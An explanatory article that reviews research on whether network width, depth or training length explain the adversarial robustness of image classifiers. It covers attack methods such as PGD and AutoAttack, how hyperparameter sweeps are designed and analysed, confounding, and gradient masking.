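# Do network width, depth or training length explain adversarial robustness? What hyperparameter sweeps show

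## What is being varied, and what is being measured?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause an error. Most of the research concerns neural networks that label images. Such a network may label a photograph of a whale correctly but label an altered copy "turtle", although a person sees no difference between the two. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. Some networks fail under much smaller changes than others. To find out whether network size or training length explains the difference, researchers run sweeps, in which they train many networks that differ in chosen settings and attack each one.

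### Why a small change can do so much

The effect occurs even without a neural network, for example in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images. Each image is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "7" if this score is positive and "3" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a certain 7 scores +3.

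Now suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.1. The attacker does best by darkening or lightening each pixel according to the sign of its weight, so that every change lowers the score. Each pixel contributes only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 784 together lower the score by 3.92, from +3 to −0.92, and the classifier now labels the image "3". In general, the shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. (This ignores the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, which would shrink the shift somewhat.) If the changes were the same size but had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14.

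In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that the shift in a linear model's output grows with the number of input dimensions, while the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. Their linear classifier of 3s and 7s made errors on 1.6% of clean images and on 99% of attacked ones at ε = 0.25. They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave in a largely linear way. The linear case makes this claim about deep networks plausible but does not establish it.

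### Measures of robustness

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. It usually consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a maximum size ε. Under the max norm, written ℓ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. For MNIST, the common choice is the same norm with ε = 0.3.

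Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit ε. Attacks sometimes miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

The other common measure is the distance from each input to the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives exact formulas for a linear classifier under both norms. The ℓ2 distance is the absolute score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and the ℓ∞ distance is the absolute score divided by the sum of absolute weights. The 7 in the example above has an ℓ∞ distance of 3/39.2, about 0.077, which is why ε = 0.1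 was enough. Deep networks have no such formula, so the DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to that approximation's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of the resulting change by the length of the image vector and average over the test set. The search is greedy, so it may overshoot the true distance.

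Average distance and robust accuracy can rank networks differently. If one network has every test image at distance 0.05, and another has half its images at 0.01 and half at 0.09, the average distance is 0.05 for both. At ε = 0.03, the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%; at ε = 0.06, the first has 0% and the second still has 50%. Sweeps that report different measures, or robust accuracy at different ε, may therefore disagree without either being wrong. Average distance can also be hard to estimate. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) estimates it for networks of many widths using ℓ2 attacks of sizes up to 2.0, and the attacks failed mainly on the largest models. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the models that matter most to a claim about width.

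### How the attacks work

The basic tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss, a number that is high when the network assigns low probability to the correct label, and the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises that loss. Under an ℓ∞ threat model the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
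2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all pixels in the valid range.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then check the label.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

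where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, 𝒮 for the allowed changes and Π for the projection in the fourth step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. On MNIST they took 40 rounds of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. The repetition matters. A single step of size ε, the "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues, is exact for a linear two-class model, but it left an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 32.7% accuracy where PGD left it with 3.5%.

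PGD still requires someone to choose a step size, and its usual loss can have a gradient of almost zero when the network is very confident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes that choice and runs four attacks with fixed settings. One is a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best point so far. Another uses the same step rule with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries up to 5,000 random changes per image, keeping those that help.

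AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the individual attacks left robust accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and the four together left 44.04%, compared with the 47.04% originally reported. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and obtained a lower figure than the original paper for all but one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 validation images. With a sample of that size, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the differences between neighbouring settings in a sweep may be no larger than that.

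### Two ways to train

Standard training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss on unmodified inputs:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD is used to approximate it. For each small batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the adversarial examples it has found.

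With standard training, the larger of two networks that Mądry and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. With adversarial training, the same architecture reached 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, a loss of about eight points and a gain of about 42. A sweep has to keep the two methods apart, since a setting could help under one and do nothing under the other. Adversarial sweeps also tend to be smaller because adversarial training takes more computation. With seven PGD steps per batch, as in those experiments, each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

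### Width, depth and training length

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each layer. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, width is the number of channels in each layer. Increasing depth or width raises the parameter count, the total number of adjustable weights, but at different rates.

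Doubling the width of every hidden layer quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers. Two adjacent layers of 128 units have 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights between them, and two layers of 256 have 65,536. Doubling the depth adds more matrices of the old size, so it roughly doubles the weights between hidden layers if the network already has many layers. In small networks the total grows more slowly because the input size stays fixed. For example, a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs has about 134,000 weights, most of them in the first layer. Doubling its width multiplies the total by 2.5, while doubling the number of hidden layers multiplies it by less than 1.4.

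Much robustness research uses wide residual networks, a convolutional design introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). WRN-d-k has d layers and k times the basic number of channels. The layers form three groups with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, and the depth is six times the number of blocks per group, plus four (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). At depth 40, the parameter count roughly quadruples each time k doubles, going from 0.6 million at k = 1 to 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million at k = 2, 4 and 8. Going from WRN-16-10 to WRN-28-10 doubles the blocks per group from two to four and roughly doubles the parameter count, from 17.1 to 36.5 million. The claim that bigger networks are more robust is too vague to test, because networks with quite different shapes, such as WRN-40-8 and WRN-28-10, can have almost the same number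 of parameters.

Training length is the number of epochs, or passes over the training data, or else the number of optimization steps, meaning updates to the weights. The batch size converts one into the other. *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019) trains a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs in batches of 128. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that schedule comes to 391 steps per epoch and about 78,000 in all. With batches of 64 the same 200 epochs would contain twice as many steps. (The rounds inside a PGD attack are also "steps" in much of the literature, but they change the image and leave the weights alone.)

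### Picking a winner and testing an explanation

Most sweeps are run to find a good model. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its weighted similarity to the training examples. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the fully connected networks over widths of 64, 128 and 256, depths of 2 to 5, three learning rates (the size of each weight update) and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They describe searching all 108 combinations under both standard and adversarial training, but their separate account of adversarial training lists a smaller grid of 16 combinations, with two values for each hyperparameter.

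The researchers attacked only the network with the highest clean validation accuracy from each search. This is a sensible way to compare families of models, and the kernel machines were more robust than the ordinarily trained networks on most of the image sets. But it shows almost nothing about width or depth, because the other networks were never attacked. Clean accuracy is also not a neutral selection criterion. In the same study, a WRN-28-10 had higher clean accuracy than a much smaller convolutional network but lost robust accuracy faster as ε grew. If the researchers had attacked all 108 ordinarily trained networks, they could have compared 36 at each width, with the same mix of other settings in each group.

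A sweep that tests an explanation keeps the results from settings that performed poorly as well as those that performed best. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, sorts hyperparameters into three roles. The scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect is being measured. Nuisance hyperparameters must be retuned for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant, which limits how widely the conclusion applies. If the question is whether more hidden layers help, the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best rate usually changes with depth.

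*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) is an early large sweep, but it measures clean accuracy rather than robustness. It reports on 3⁷ = 2,187 CIFAR-10 models, all of which fit the training data almost perfectly, and uses the spread in their test results to judge proposed explanations of generalization. *Concave Certificates* (2026) studies robustness by varying width and depth one at a time under adversarial training on MNIST, with ten runs per setting. It measures the gap between training and test accuracy, which is called the robust generalization gap when both are robust accuracies.

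Any sweep needs a rule for when to stop training. *The Price of Robustness* trains each network until it classifies at least 99% of the training data correctly, so training length can differ between widths. For MNIST, it therefore adds runs in which every width is trained for seven epochs. That fixes training length but leaves networks of different widths at different stages of fitting the data, so neither rule is the correct one.

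### The three hypotheses

The width hypothesis is that robustness increases with the number of units or channels per layer. The best-known argument for it comes from Mądry and colleagues, who argued that a simple boundary may separate the training points, but separating the ε-sized boxes around those points takes a more complicated boundary and hence a larger network. Their smallest MNIST networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, making the adversarially trained network ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% but robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

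The depth hypothesis makes the same claim about the number of layers. The capacity argument supports it about equally well, since extra layers also allow a more complicated boundary.

The hypothesis about training length is less settled, because longer training might either increase or reduce robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that during adversarial training the error on clean validation images had levelled off while the error on adversarial ones had not, and they began using the adversarial error to decide when to stop. In the same revision they widened the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Clean test error fell from 0.84% to an average of 0.782%, but we can't tell from those figures how much of the fall came from the width and how much from the new stopping rule.

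## What would a sweep have to show before a setting counts as an explanation?

Goodfellow and colleagues widened their network and changed its stopping rule in the same revision, so their result doesn't show which change lowered the error. The same fault can occur in a sweep of hundreds of networks, where it is harder to see.

Take a made-up case in which robust accuracy depends on only two settings, width and training length:

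| | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow network | 44% | 50% |
| Wide network | 46% | 52% |

Widening the network adds two points at either training length, from 44 to 46 with short training and from 50 to 52 with long training. Suppose a researcher has ten networks of each width, but nine of the narrow ones and only one of the wide ones had long training. The narrow networks then average 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 44 = 49.4, and the wide ones average 0.1 × 52 + 0.9 × 46 = 46.6. The narrow networks average 2.8 points higher, although the wide ones score higher at each training length.

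This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Training length is the confounder here because it varies with width and also affects robustness. Even a careful researcher could end up with this imbalance, for example if the wide runs hit a time limit or if the data came from published models trained in different ways.

### Three things "explains" can mean

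In the unbalanced set of twenty networks, width predicts robust accuracy fairly well. It accounts for 38% of the variance, and narrower networks tend to have higher robust accuracy. But narrowing a network would lower its robust accuracy by two points.

Width has a real and perfectly consistent effect in this table, but it accounts for only a tenth of the variation. With one network in each cell, the variance of the four scores is 10, of which width contributes 1 and training length 9. Width's share depends on the range of settings the researcher chose. If the researcher had chosen training schedules whose scores differed by two points instead of six, width would have accounted for half.

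Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, make a related distinction between explanation and regularization (changing the training so that the network does better on new data). Penalizing large weights often improves test performance. Yet in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can greatly change the size of the weights without changing the outputs. Weight size can therefore be useful to penalize without being a reliable explanation. Cheng and colleagues instead ask whether a quantity goes consistently with better generalization across many trained models, and one of their tests is R², the share of variance that a linear fit captures. This is a sensible requirement, but it only concerns association. In the unbalanced set above, width would have a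 respectable R² even though the fitted slope would have the wrong sign.

For width, depth or training length to count as an explanation of robustness, a sweep should show that changing that setting alone changes robust accuracy, that the effect has the same direction under different training recipes, and that it accounts for a large part of the variation in robust accuracy over the ranges people use. Few sweeps are designed to show all three.

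### Laying out the runs

The smallest sweep starts from one recipe and varies one setting at a time. With seven settings and three values each, it takes 15 runs. It measures the effect of width only at that recipe. If width helped only under long training, and the starting recipe was short, the sweep would show no effect of width.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* also warns about varying only one or two settings to test a measured property of the network, such as the size of its weights. Widening the network might change both the property and the test result, which would make the property look like a cause even if it had no effect on the result.

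A full grid includes a network for every combination of values. For the same seven settings, that means 2,187 networks, and this study ran that full grid. Each value of each setting appears equally often with every combination of the others, so the reversal in the made-up case cannot occur as long as no runs are missing. For each setting, the grid also contains 729 groups of three networks that differ only in that setting.

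A paired design is built around those like-for-like comparisons. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) combined five widths, five depths, five learning rates, four training-set sizes and two image datasets, and trained each of the 1,000 combinations ten times. They then took two combinations that differed in a single setting, such as a depth of two blocks against three, and compared all 100 pairings of the runs. The networks form a grid, but the analysis keeps each contrast separate, so it can show whether widening helps under one recipe and hurts under another. "Robust" in their title refers to predictions that hold across experimental conditions, and they did not attack the networks. Someone without the compute for a grid could still draw recipes at random and train one narrow and one wide network under each.

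### What "all else equal" leaves unequal

Two networks of different width can't be equal in everything else, so a researcher has to choose what to match.

The simplest rule is to train every network for the same number of epochs, which shows what happens when someone swaps the network and leaves the rest of the training script alone. *Fantastic Generalization Measures* rejects this rule when the goal is explanation. Some networks learn faster than others, so they reach a lower training loss in the same number of epochs, and that difference alone can predict much of the difference on test data. The study instead stopped training each network once its training loss reached 0.01.

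Training every network to the same loss also has drawbacks. The networks in that study often could not reach a loss of 0.01 when the training images included random variations, so the researchers left out this data augmentation, although it is a normal part of training image classifiers. Networks of different widths also train for different lengths of time under this rule. And width may affect robustness partly by affecting how closely the network fits its training data, in which case holding the loss equal removes part of the effect under study.

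Equal compute matters to someone with a fixed compute budget. Doubling the channels in every layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic per image, so a network of twice the width gets about 50 epochs where the narrow one gets 200. None of the sweeps described in this section holds compute equal, but the made-up table shows how the winner can depend on whether compute or epochs are held equal. If the budget allows "long" training for the narrow network but only "short" training for the wide one, the narrow network wins by 50 to 46. At equal epochs, the wide one wins by two points.

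Networks in a sweep need equal tuning effort, which is easy to overlook. Using one learning rate for every network can favor some sizes, because the best rate can change with size. Giving one network more attempts also favors it. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of 12 tries will average about 0.8 points above the mean and the best of three about 0.4, so the network with more tries gains about 0.4 points from the extra tries alone. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem when comparing network designs on CIFAR-10 by trying the same sets of training hyperparameters on each design and reporting its best result.

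### Seeds and missing runs

A random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Two runs that differ only in their seeds reach different robust accuracies. If the standard deviation between seeds is one point, the difference between a single narrow run and a single wide run has a standard error of 1.4 points, which makes a two-point effect hard to distinguish from chance. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points.

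Because of this noise, Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which error differed by less than about two percentage points on 10,000 test images. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths remained. They attribute this to all the networks having far more parameters than they needed, but their widest networks were also only twice as wide as their narrowest (400 channels against 200). For comparison, Mądry and colleagues gained 2.1 points of robust accuracy from a tenfold increase in width. Averaging over many seeds and recipes can detect an effect well below two points, so discarding 92% of the comparisons does not show that width had no effect on clean error. The remaining 328 can't be used to estimate the typical size of the effect either, because they were selected for their large differences.

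Discarding runs that fail to train is another kind of selection. *Fantastic Generalization Measures* discarded the networks that missed its target loss, fewer than 5% of the total, and Dziugaite and colleagues discarded 300 of 10,000. Discarding so few does little harm if the failures are spread evenly across settings. But suppose ten narrow networks all train properly and average 48% robust accuracy, while eight of ten wide ones average 50% and the other two collapse to 10%. The wide networks lead by two points if the failures are excluded, but average 42% and trail by six if they are included. The first comparison describes width when training works, and the second describes the average result of training a wide network once.

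In adversarial training, failed runs may be important evidence. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest MNIST networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict the same class for every input. This failure was a main part of their case for larger networks, and a sweep that kept only networks with high training accuracy would have excluded it.

### Ranking a thousand networks at once

With many settings in play, a researcher needs a way to summarize thousands of comparisons. The usual tool is Kendall's τ, which looks only at order. Take every pair of networks and ask whether the one with more parameters (or more of some other quantity μ) also has the higher value of the outcome g. Agreement counts +1, disagreement −1 and a tie 0, and τ is the average:

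$$\tau = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{sgn}(g_i - g_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i - \mu_j).$$

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, −1 means a perfectly reversed order, and 0 means no overall tendency. In the made-up set of twenty networks, 100 pairs differ in width. The wider network has the higher robust accuracy in only 19 of them, and τ is −0.33.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures* introduced a remedy. For each setting k, compute τ separately in every small group of networks that differ only in that setting, then average over the groups:

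$$\psi_k = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{k-1},\theta_{k+1},\dots,\theta_n}\big[\tau(\{\theta : \theta_k \in \Theta_k\})\big].$$

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the settings, and Θ_k is the list of values setting k can take. With one network in each cell of the made-up table, τ for width is +1 at both short and long training, so ψ is 1.

The study shows why this matters with a hypothetical measure that tracks depth perfectly and is otherwise random. In the study's grid, this measure would have a respectable-looking pooled τ of 0.362 but an average ψ over the seven settings of just 0.11. Pooling also hid a large difference in the study's real results. The pooled τ between parameter count and the generalization gap (the extra error on test data) was −0.175. Among networks that differed only in depth, τ was −0.909, so the larger network nearly always had the smaller gap. Among those that differed only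 in width, it was −0.171. These results are for clean accuracy and are not direct evidence about robustness, but they show that changing the parameter count through depth can be a quite different intervention from changing it through width.

### The same method applied to robustness

In 2023, Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, carried the approach over to adversarial training. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied eight settings:

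- the architecture: ResNet18 (a residual network with 18 layers), WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10;
- the training method: standard training, ordinary adversarial training, or one of two variants with modified losses, TRADES and MART;
- one or ten attack steps during training;
- the optimizer: plain stochastic gradient descent, or a version that also perturbs the weights;
- a batch size of 32, 64, 128 or 256;
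- data augmentation, extra training data and early stopping, each either on or off.

The total of 1,344 runs matches a full grid of 1,152 adversarial runs and 192 standard ones, if standard training, which has no attack steps to vary, is run once for each combination of the other settings. That leaves one run per combination, with no repeats using other seeds. All runs were set to last 200 epochs, so early stopping is the only setting that affects training length.

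The main outcome was the robust generalization gap (training minus test robust accuracy) under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. It ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks resisted every attack on their training images, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test images.

Kim and colleagues found that ψ varied a great deal from group to group, and they proposed a second average. Where ψ varies one setting and holds the rest fixed, π holds one setting fixed and varies all the others:

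$$\pi_k = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_k}\big[\tau(\{\theta : \theta_i \in \Theta_i\ \ \forall i \neq k\})\big].$$

Holding a setting fixed is useful when that setting shifts a measure so much that networks with different values of it are not comparable. For example, the logarithm of the product of all the layers' weight sizes is between about 50 and 100 for ResNet18 and between 140 and 200 for WRN-28-10. This measure's pooled τ with the gap is 0.18, but the average τ within a single architecture is 0.37.

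Kim and colleagues present π as an answer to Simpson's paradox, which they say can make ψ misleading. But ψ better fits a question about width or depth because it changes only the setting of interest. It can hide disagreement between groups, since a setting that helps in half of them and hurts in the other half averages to zero. π still pools seven settings, and it avoids confounding only because the grid is balanced.

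These are the results for parameter count, where ± gives the standard deviation across groups:

| Outcome | Networks compared | τ with parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Robust generalization gap | All pooled | −0.03 |
| Robust generalization gap | Groups differing only in architecture (ψ) | 0.05 ± 0.47 |
| Robust generalization gap | Groups with similar loss on adversarial training examples | −0.23 ± 0.17 |
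| Test robust accuracy | All pooled | 0.02 |
| Test robust accuracy | Groups differing only in architecture (ψ) | 0.14 ± 0.44 |

The pooled −0.03 means that when two networks had different architectures, the larger one had the larger gap in roughly 48% of cases. As a predictor of the gap across all these recipes, size was about as good as a coin. But the third row shows how much depends on what one holds equal. Among networks that fitted their adversarial training examples about equally well, the larger ones tended to have somewhat smaller gaps. (Kim and colleagues sorted the finished networks by loss because TRADES and MART minimize different losses from ordinary adversarial training, which makes a common stopping point hard to define.)

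The spread of ±0.47 may be due to chance rather than to size helping under some recipes and harming under others. By the formula, each group contains three networks, and three networks in random order would give a larger standard deviation, 0.64.

The −0.03 describes how network size relates to the gap between training and test robust accuracy, so it doesn't show that size is irrelevant to robustness. A network with 0% robust accuracy on both training and test images has a gap of zero, and networks from standard training, which have almost no robustness, can look excellent on this measure. Among the networks with low adversarial training loss, a linear fit on that loss and parameter count accounted for 87% of the variance in the gap but only 10% of the variance in test robust accuracy. The last row of the table gives a ψ of 0.14 for size and test robust accuracy, which means that the larger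 of two architectures had the higher accuracy about 57% of the time, if few pairs tied. With some 450 groups, this slight advantage is probably more than chance.

The study also covers only three architectures, and no two of them differ only in width. WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10 have the same width but different depths, with four and five blocks per group respectively, while ResNet18 differs from both in width, depth and layout. The results are further limited by the attack, ten-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. The study therefore provides little evidence about width itself, and is most useful here as a model of how to run and interpret a large grid.

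They also examined more than 100 published models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained networks. These models vary widely in size, but they are not a sweep. They could not be analyzed in as much depth because information about their training, such as whether the makers had used early stopping, was missing.

### Averages that hide failures

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averages such as ψ. They argue that a theory should be judged by the condition in which it does worst. For each pair of combinations that differ in one setting, they counted how often a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalization gap, over all pairings of seeds. Then they took the highest error rate over all conditions. They tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons, and each measure, including those that did well on average, was wrong every time in at least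 one condition.

By this standard, a single recipe under which wider networks are reliably less robust would refute the claim that width explains robustness. That seems too strict in practice. A setting that helps with 95% of recipes is worth knowing about, and with enough conditions some will fail by chance, which is partly why they filtered out noise first. But the worst cases are still worth examining. When they looked at where one of the better measures failed under changes of depth, almost all the failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. A researcher can learn from this where to trust the measure, which the average would have hidden.

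Zhang and Louis (2025) extend this criticism in *Position*. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on small images of clothing and tracked its path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and sums the products over all routes. With one optimizer, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimizer at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction. Cutting the second optimizer's learning rate to a tenth brought the path norm back above 100,000. The network's test error barely changed throughout. Zhang and Louis call such measures fragile and want anyone who proposes one to publish how it behaves across learning rates and optimizers.

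Parameter count is almost perfectly stable by their instability score, as expected of a number that training cannot alter, so stability is clearly not enough to make a setting an explanation. If a tenfold change in learning rate can reverse the trend of a respected measure, a width trend found at one learning rate in a robustness sweep needs checking at others before anybody builds a theory on it.

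### Does size work through clean accuracy?

Even if a careful sweep finds that wider networks are more robust, width might act through a mediator, a quantity that the setting changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The obvious candidate is clean accuracy. Unlike a confounder, a mediator is part of the setting's effect. If width improves robustness only by raising clean accuracy, widening a network still makes it more robust, but so should any other method that raises clean accuracy by as much.

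Clean and robust accuracy are linked partly by arithmetic. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, a tenfold increase in width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. Of the images each network classified correctly without an attack, the narrow one still got 55% right under attack and the wide one 52%. By this measure, the wide network's robust accuracy was higher because it classified more images correctly to begin with, not because its correct answers were harder to change.

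Cubuk and colleagues asked whether larger models are more robust because they have more parameters or because they have higher clean accuracy. They used an automated search that generated network designs and trained each one briefly on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Across 9,360 designs, robust accuracy correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of parameters. They suggested that earlier researchers had found larger networks more robust because enlarging the usual designs also raises their clean accuracy. The two designs that the search selected for robustness had 2.3 and 3.5 million parameters. After similar training, both were more robust than the design selected for clean accuracy alone, which had 4.9 million.

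The search is old and its measurements were rough. Each design trained for only ten epochs on 25,000 images, and the attack used a single gradient step. After ten epochs, clean accuracy partly reflects how fast a design learns, so designs that learn faster could score higher on both clean accuracy and robustness for that reason alone.

Even in the study's own results, clean accuracy doesn't fully explain robust accuracy. Among designs with more than 85% clean accuracy, robust accuracy spanned 22 points, although most designs were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 2.6. After the same adversarial training, one of the selected designs and the baseline both reached 95.1% clean accuracy, but under a large single-step attack their accuracy fell to 51.8% and 26.4%, respectively. Clean accuracy is an even poorer guide when training methods differ. Standard training gave Mądry and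 colleagues their highest clean accuracy, 95.2%, but a robust accuracy of 3.5%. Clean accuracy could therefore explain the effect of size only among networks trained in much the same way.

A sweep could test width as an explanation by raising the clean accuracy of narrow networks in several different ways and checking whether robust accuracy rises as much as it does with width. This is a stronger test than comparing wide and narrow networks with equal clean accuracy. A narrow network that matches a wide one must have had some other advantage, perhaps more data or a better learning rate, and that advantage may also affect robustness.

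Clean accuracy may also be the wrong mediator. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted images are forms of the same phenomenon. If adding random noise to an image often makes a classifier err, there are many errors near that image, and an attacker needs to find only the closest. If they are right, accuracy under noise should track robust accuracy across widths more closely than clean accuracy does. Testing this would add little compute to a sweep, because noisy images need no gradient steps.

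## Can the attack itself create the trend?

An attack creates a false trend when it fails more often at one end of a sweep than at the other. If it overstates every network's robustness by the same amount, the differences between settings are still correct.

Two published CIFAR-10 networks show how large the error can be. Croce and Hein attacked both with a version of PGD that used the ordinary training loss. Robust accuracy was 79.67% for a network by Atzmon and colleagues and 44.75% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under the four attacks in AutoAttack together, it was 40.22% and 44.04%. If the Atzmon network had been the widest in a sweep and the Mądry network the narrowest, the weaker attack would have made width appear to raise robust accuracy by 35 points when width actually lowered it by about four.

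### Larger outputs, same decisions

In the first of those networks, almost every entry of the loss gradient was exactly zero. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative.

A logistic model with two classes is enough to show how it happens. The model computes a score w·x + b and picks a class by its sign. Let y be +1 or −1 for the correct class, and let the margin m be y times the score, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the image is

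$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{y}{1+e^{m}}\,w.$$

For an image with a margin of 2, the fraction is 1/(1 + e²), so the gradient is about 0.12 times the weights, which is large enough for PGD to work.

Multiplying the weights and the bias by 100 keeps the sign of every score, so the model makes the same decision on every possible image and its true robustness is unchanged. But the margin rises to 200, and the gradient shrinks to roughly 10⁻⁸⁵ times the old weights. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image stays where it started.

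Random restarts don't help either. In the linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, with 784 weights of ±0.05, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the score by 3.92, which easily overturns a margin of 2. A random starting point typically shifts that margin by only 0.08. After the rescaling, the starting margin is therefore about 200, with a standard deviation of 8. The gradient stays at zero until the margin drops below about 104, so a random start would have to land twelve standard deviations below the mean to give the attack a nonzero gradient.

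The cut-off is about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 745 in 64-bit, so the same attack would succeed in 64-bit. PGD can also weaken well before the gradient reaches zero. With several classes, the gradient contains one term that lowers the correct class's output and others that raise the wrong ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class leads by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the first term disappears. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies such rounding, along with underflow to zero, as a key reason why attacks based on the ordinary loss overestimate robustness.

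Training length is the setting most obviously at risk, because training enlarges the outputs. Once a model classifies all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up its weights. In the logistic model, raising the margin from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018, even if the decision boundary does not move. A PGD attack may then find fewer adversarial examples with every extra epoch. Anyone who reports delayed robustness, which is said to appear in standard training long after clean accuracy has levelled off, has to rule out this artefact first. Width could show the same artefact if wide networks fit the training data sooner, because after the same number of epochs they would have had longer to enlarge their outputs.

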